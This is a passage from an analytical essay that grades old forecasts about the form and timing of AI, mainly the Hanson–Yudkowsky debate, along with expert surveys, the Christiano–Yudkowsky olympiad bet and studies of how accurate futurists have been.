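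A more useful measurement was available by 2013. Katja Grace, in a study for Yudkowsky's own institute, had compared the sources of progress on several kinds of task, such as chess and factoring large numbers. Brundage (2015), in *Modeling Progress in AI*, gives her result: better algorithms had contributed 50% to 100% as much as better hardware. The share due to algorithms was therefore between

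0.5 / 1.5 ≈ 33% and 1 / 2 = 50%.

Researchers later estimated 38% for language models, which falls inside this range. Luck may explain part of the agreement, since the tasks were different and other estimates for language models go as low as 5%. Still, anyone who had assumed Grace's ratio would hold would have done better than Yudkowsky, who expected algorithms to dominate.

Extrapolating a trend misleads people who don't ask what produces it. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year, and that within ten years it would be rising by more than a year annually. In *futurist predictions*, Luu puts the US increase at that time at 0.2 years per year. Kurzweil also expected the growth of computer performance to keep accelerating. According to Luu, engineers already knew that shrinking transistors would soon stop bringing the usual gains in speed, and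 undergraduate classes covered the problem.

*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) proposes testing trends whose causes are unclear by asking whether the pattern would still have appeared if history had gone a little differently. Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, does well on this test because the growth of computing has already survived several changes of technology. One of Hanson's models, which treated the growth of brains, hunting, farming and industry as a single series to estimate when the next revolution would come, does badly. Industry might have begun in ancient Greece, or much later if Europe had lacked coal, and the series would then have given a different date.

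Hanson did best when he reasoned from economics, because the patterns he drew on from other industries had causes that also exist in AI. Designs had converged in those industries because makers copied what worked and bought from the same suppliers, and AI companies do both. His comparison of brain emulation with moving old software to a new computer didn't hold, because the conditions that let programmers write an emulator don't exist for the brain. Engineers built the old computer in clean layers and documented what each instruction does. Nobody designed the brain, and researchers still can't reliably tell from a picture of a synapse what it does.

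### Brains, theories and the state of the field

Cannell and Legg made good use of brain research because they relied on experiments that could have contradicted their views. The rewired ferrets might have stayed blind, and the recordings of dopamine cells might not have matched the theory of reward learning.

Yudkowsky's main evidence from biology was weaker. He compared humans with chimpanzees, whose brains are about a quarter the size of ours. He gave little weight to size and credited better algorithms with most of the gap in ability. A believer in large networks could have used the same comparison to argue that the gap came from evolution enlarging a design that already worked. One comparison can't decide between these explanations, but Yudkowsky based a forecast about hardware on his explanation.

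Extrapolating from the current state of the field worked when people understood what had caused it. Halevy, Norvig and Pereira noticed in 2009 that plentiful text had made simple programs fairly good at translation. People were going to keep writing and computers were going to keep getting cheaper, so this advantage was likely to last. In 2008 Yudkowsky noticed, also correctly, that AI designs had little in common. But designs varied because none worked very well, and they became more alike once one did.

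People inside a field may see such changes sooner. Luu, who joined Google in 2013, recalls that by 2012 quite a few employees independently wanted the company to bet heavily on deep learning. But being well informed was not enough, since Luu also mentions a competitor that had the same information and missed the opportunity for years.

The two most ambitious designs based on a theory of mind, Cyc and CogPrime, did not come close to general intelligence. Hutter and Mahoney also had a theory, and theirs was right. The difference may lie in the work each theory led people to do. Hutter offered prizes for making a compressed file smaller, so anyone could try any method and find out within hours whether it had worked. Lenat and Goertzel specified what their systems must contain, and neither could test his central claim until people had built nearly all of his system. Both therefore worked for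 decades without a result they had to accept as a refutation.

### Asking experts

Poll respondents were better at rejecting ideas than at choosing between them. The most-cited researchers in Müller and Bostrom's poll rejected brain emulation, and hand-coded knowledge had few supporters at AGI-09. Experience helps people see what an approach lacks, but respondents would have needed the results of research that nobody had yet done to pick the winner from the remaining approaches. Most respondents at AGI-09 instead chose a combination of methods, which failed.

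Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, shows that one successful poll can mean little. His examples concern dates, but they also reveal how experts arrive at their answers. In 2016, Grace asked 352 AI researchers when machines would reach 32 milestones. By 2023 the median answer had proved too early for six milestones and too late for another six, which looked like excellent judgment. In 2022 she asked a mostly new group the same questions, and nine milestones came sooner than the median answer while none came later. The group even gave future dates for some achievements that had already happened. It predicted that AI would play poker well enough to win the World Series in 2027, although a program had reached that level in 2019.

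The typical predicted date moved back by three years between the two surveys, which were six years apart. The researchers seem to have partly reported how hard a task felt rather than when a machine would do it. Their sense of difficulty was also unreliable. In 2016 they expected a machine to fold laundry as well as the best humans by about 2021, and to prove theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal in 2066. No machine folded laundry that well by 2023, but AI was proving such theorems by 2026.

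Armstrong and colleagues explain why experience helps so little here. Studies of many professions have found that experts judge well when they repeat similar tasks and soon learn whether they were right. Chess players get this feedback after every game, but someone who forecasts the nature of advanced AI does it once or twice and waits decades for the answer.

### Who won the debate?

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a review posted on LessWrong in 2023, scored the debate with the surprise test. The reviewer concluded that Hanson had probably done a little better, but thought that readers who weighted the topics differently could reasonably call it about even or say Hanson had done much better.

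The reviewer considered five items fairly clear. Yudkowsky won two of them, by dismissing Cyc and by expecting AI before brain emulation. Hanson won the other three, by expecting that AIs would be able to share learned content, that improvements would spread between projects, and that computing power would matter a great deal. The reviewer found three other topics too ambiguous to settle: the value of human knowledge, the number of insights needed, and the simplicity of the design.

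A score of 3 to 2 is the closest result possible with five items. If two forecasters were equally good and each item went to one of them at random, one or the other would win 3 to 2 in 20 of 32 cases, or about 63% of the time. Small changes in the counting also reverse the result.

| How the items count | Hanson | Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|
| As the reviewer called them | 3 | 2 |
| Computing power counts twice | 4 | 2 |
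| Cyc counts twice | 3 | 3 |
| Sharing content and spreading improvements count as one | 2 | 2 |
| Sharing content is a draw | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Sharing content goes to Yudkowsky | 2 | 3 |

The reviewer thought it would be odd to give Cyc more weight than computing power. That is reasonable, because computing power affected far more of what happened afterwards. But there is also a good case for merging the two items about sharing, since Hanson won both largely because most developers adopted the same design.

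Readers objected most to the item on sharing content. One had expected Yudkowsky to win it, because exchanging knowledge directly between two language models seemed nearly impossible. Another agreed, adding that developers mostly retrain their systems from scratch, which would have been very surprising on Hanson's view. Others replied with examples of averaged and connected networks. A draw seems fairest, since developers found ways to reuse learned content but rarely managed it between separately trained language models.

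Readers also raised objections about computing power. One imagined sending either modern processors or modern research papers back to 2008, and thought the papers would have led to more progress. That may be true, but the reader also expected people in 2008 to buy or build faster hardware once they had the right algorithms, which concedes much of Hanson's point. Another reader thought Yudkowsky did better overall because his mistakes, such as dismissing large and simple neural networks, could be corrected without giving up the rest of his argument. This reader didn't know how to defend Hanson's position at all. A third objected to the whole exercise, arguing that language models are overhyped and won't lead to general AI.

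Yudkowsky claimed in 2021 that he had come off better than Hanson. His main evidence was the Go programs AlphaGo and AlphaZero, which he said had surprised people with Hanson's outlook, judging by what they had written beforehand. He added that one can always find a smooth trend afterwards that makes an event look unsurprising. That warning is fair, but it applies equally to his own view. Paul Christiano, who was debating him at the time, offered to bet on almost anything and let Yudkowsky choose the subject.

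Christiano and Yudkowsky put numbers on one question, whether an AI would perform at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. Christiano gave it 8% and Yudkowsky at least 16%. AI systems from OpenAI and Google reached that level in July 2025, so the outcome favours Yudkowsky by at least 2 to 1, or one bit. The question was about timing, so the result is of little use in judging predictions about what form AI would take. But the two men needed only a few messages to make forecasts that could be scored without interpretation, while readers of a 700-page debate were still arguing about who had won it. One of those readers compared vague forecasters to astrologers, who are skilled at writing things that people will later take for correct predictions.

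### Should forecasters trust only tested ideas?

Much of the original debate was about method. Hanson thought that people can't reliably tell a real explanation of the past from one they have fitted to it, so he wanted forecasters to use only ideas that had already yielded successful predictions. The 2023 reviewer thought the outcome supported this rule. Yudkowsky had based his forecasts about computing power on his own account of human evolution, and they mostly failed. Hanson had used ordinary economics to predict that AI designs would converge, and they did.

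Yudkowsky defended another method in "The Weak Inside View", a chapter of Hanson and Yudkowsky. He agreed that past cases are the best guide when the new case closely resembles them, as when a student estimates how long a thesis will take. For something without precedent, he thought people had to reason from causes and accept only loose conclusions, for example that progress should speed up at some point. His guess that a desktop computer could run a mind was much more exact than this method allows, though he called it rough.

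Hanson's rule is sensible, but his own record supports it less than the reviewer suggested. He broke the rule by backing Cyc because of a lesson that Lenat had drawn from a single program, since that lesson had not yet predicted anything. He also called it "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from feeding raw data into the right mathematical design. Whether language models will reach human-level intelligence is still disputed, but a reader who shared his view would not have expected them to get as far as they have.

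Hanson's prediction about emulation is a more serious problem for the rule, because he mostly followed the rule. He extrapolated from steady improvements in scanners and computers and distrusted a field whose progress he couldn't measure, but he still got the order wrong. People who use only tested ideas will tend to favour the technologies those ideas describe. By 2008 neural networks had repeatedly disappointed people, so a strict follower of the rule would have had little reason to predict their success.

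Hanson also had to choose which economic pattern AI would follow. In some industries, many firms use similar methods and none gets far ahead. In others, such as internet search, one firm takes most of the market. Hanson had good reasons to think AI would resemble the first kind, since ideas leak and standards help rivals use them. But deciding which tested idea applies to a new case is a judgment, and Hanson's judgment on such questions had no track record.

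### Other studies of old predictions

Armstrong and colleagues examined five famous predictions about AI. They concluded that explicit models had done better than expert intuition, and that all the forecasters had been too confident. Their two most instructive cases are early ones. In the first, from 1955, John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Claude Shannon and Nathaniel Rochester proposed a summer workshop at Dartmouth College. They expected ten men to make significant progress in two months on problems such as getting machines to use language. Their plan was far too optimistic, even though it was detailed and carefully divided into parts, and few people knew more about computers than they did.

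In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who would later refuse to answer Müller and Bostrom's questionnaire, compared AI research to alchemy. He had no background in computing, and a careful observer at the time would have had good reason to trust the computer scientists over him, but would have been wrong to do so. Dreyfus correctly predicted that computers would find ambiguous language and object recognition very hard, and that the optimism of 1965 would fade. But he went too far in suggesting that digital computers might be near their limit.

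Armstrong and colleagues also distinguish goals that can be reached through effort and money ("grind") from those that need unexpected ideas ("insight"). They think only grind is predictable, and give brain emulation as one of the few convincing examples. Muehlhauser quotes a similar remark by McCarthy, who said in 1977 that AI needed "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", and the Einsteins first. The proportions turned out very differently, since a single company planned to spend several times the cost of the Manhattan Project in 2026 alone. The distinction has also become less clear, because years of grind have produced AI systems that can prove new theorems.

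Armstrong and colleagues recruited nine volunteers to assess Kurzweil's 1999 predictions about 2009. The volunteers made 531 assessments of 172 statements, of which 42% were true or weakly true, 46% were false or weakly false, and the rest were undecided. Kurzweil himself had reported 102 correct out of 108. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that his basic model, continued exponential growth in computing, deserved more trust than his personal judgment, because forecasters can't learn from errors they count as successes.

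Karnofsky reports in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* that a later study found 52% of Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 to be simply false. Karnofsky, who then helped to run Open Philanthropy, wanted to know how well ordinary thoughtful people predict when nobody has picked them for being right. In 2022 he had a research firm score predictions from the non-fiction of the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. The firm searched about a third of this non-fiction for predictions about technology and its effects. These are the results for predictions made at least 30 years ahead, excluding ambiguous cases.

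| Writer | Right | Wrong | Share right | Share right, technical abilities only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 44% | 73% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 47% | 51% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 32% | 41% |

Together, the three predicted what technology would be able to do more accurately than they predicted its effects on the economy and culture. They were right in 110 of 216 predictions (51%) about capabilities and 61 of 173 (35%) about effects, though Clarke made most of the predictions.

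Karnofsky called this record fine. Luu disagreed and argued that futurists are generally poor forecasters. Besides rating Kurzweil 7% accurate, Luu gave the physicist Michio Kaku 3% and the business author Patrick Dixon 10%. Kaku scored this low even though he had interviewed more than 150 scientists before writing his book. Luu found better forecasts among people who knew one subject in detail and criticised their own mistakes, such as the programmer Steve Yegge, who got about half of his predictions right. The economist Bryan Caplan reported winning all 23 of his bets, but he mostly bet against other people's rash claims, and a forecaster who does this will rarely describe anything new.

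These percentages are hard to compare because the writers made different predictions and the graders used different standards. Nobody has a good measure of how difficult the predictions were, so getting half of them right could be a very good score or a very poor one. But Karnofsky and Luu agree that many forecasters sounded far too certain.

Luu also blames poor forecasts on applying one big idea to everything. This fits Yudkowsky fairly well, since he used his theory of self-improving AI to predict how much hardware, how many people and how many competitors would be involved. Luu's other explanation, shallow knowledge, fits the AI forecasters badly, because Lenat and Goertzel knew AI thoroughly and had spent their careers building it. Their expertise may even have made it harder to abandon an approach they had put so much work into.

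Summarizing research on technology forecasting, Brundage reports that short-range forecasts usually beat long-range ones, numerical forecasts beat verbal ones, and forecasts based on models beat those based on intuition. The last finding comes from Armstrong and colleagues, so it isn't independent support for their work. They also received help from Yudkowsky's institute and Bostrom's, so they have some connection to people discussed in this report.

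### Why the comparison is weak

Hanson made every economics-based forecast in the table. If those forecasts did well, it could be because economics is a good guide to AI, because Hanson is good at using it, or because he was lucky. To tell which, we would need a dozen economists who had written down their expectations in 2008. For the same reason, ranking the methods by counting successes would be a mistake.

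Most of the grades also depended on a single development, the success of large neural networks trained on enormous amounts of text. These networks worked so well that developers no longer needed hand-coded facts or separate modules, and companies adopted the same design. Training them cost too much for small teams. A person who guessed in 2008 that such networks would succeed, for whatever reason, could have worked out many of the other answers.

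Statisticians have a formula for how much independent evidence such related results contain. If *n* results have an average correlation of *r*, they are worth about

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

independent ones. Nobody can measure *r* for these forecasts, but if it were 0.5, the 22 rows of the table would be worth 22 / 11.5 ≈ 1.9. That is far too little to show which of six methods is best.

The grades also reflect only one of the ways events could have gone. If Google had kept the transformer design secret, it might have stayed ahead for years, and Yudkowsky's forecast that improvements would stay within one project might look much better today. The growth of computing power seems less likely to have depended on one company's decision, so grades based on it are probably more reliable.

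Fame affects which forecasts people grade. Others surely used the same methods around 2005, reached conclusions that now look silly, and were forgotten. Karnofsky avoided this problem by choosing writers known for their fiction rather than their forecasts. Nobody has done the same for forecasts about the form of AI.

Finally, everyone who grades these forecasts knows what happened. Armstrong and colleagues cite research showing that people who know an outcome overestimate how predictable it was, and even misremember their own forecasts as correct. A forecaster's reputation can also distort a grade. To counter this, Armstrong and colleagues suggest imagining that somebody else, such as the Archbishop of Canterbury or the Unabomber, had made the prediction, and checking whether it still seems equally convincing. That helps with reputation, but no similar exercise can make a grader forget that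 neural networks succeeded. Explanations of why one method worked and another failed have the same weakness, because people devised them after seeing the results, and by Hanson's standard they will deserve trust once they have predicted something.
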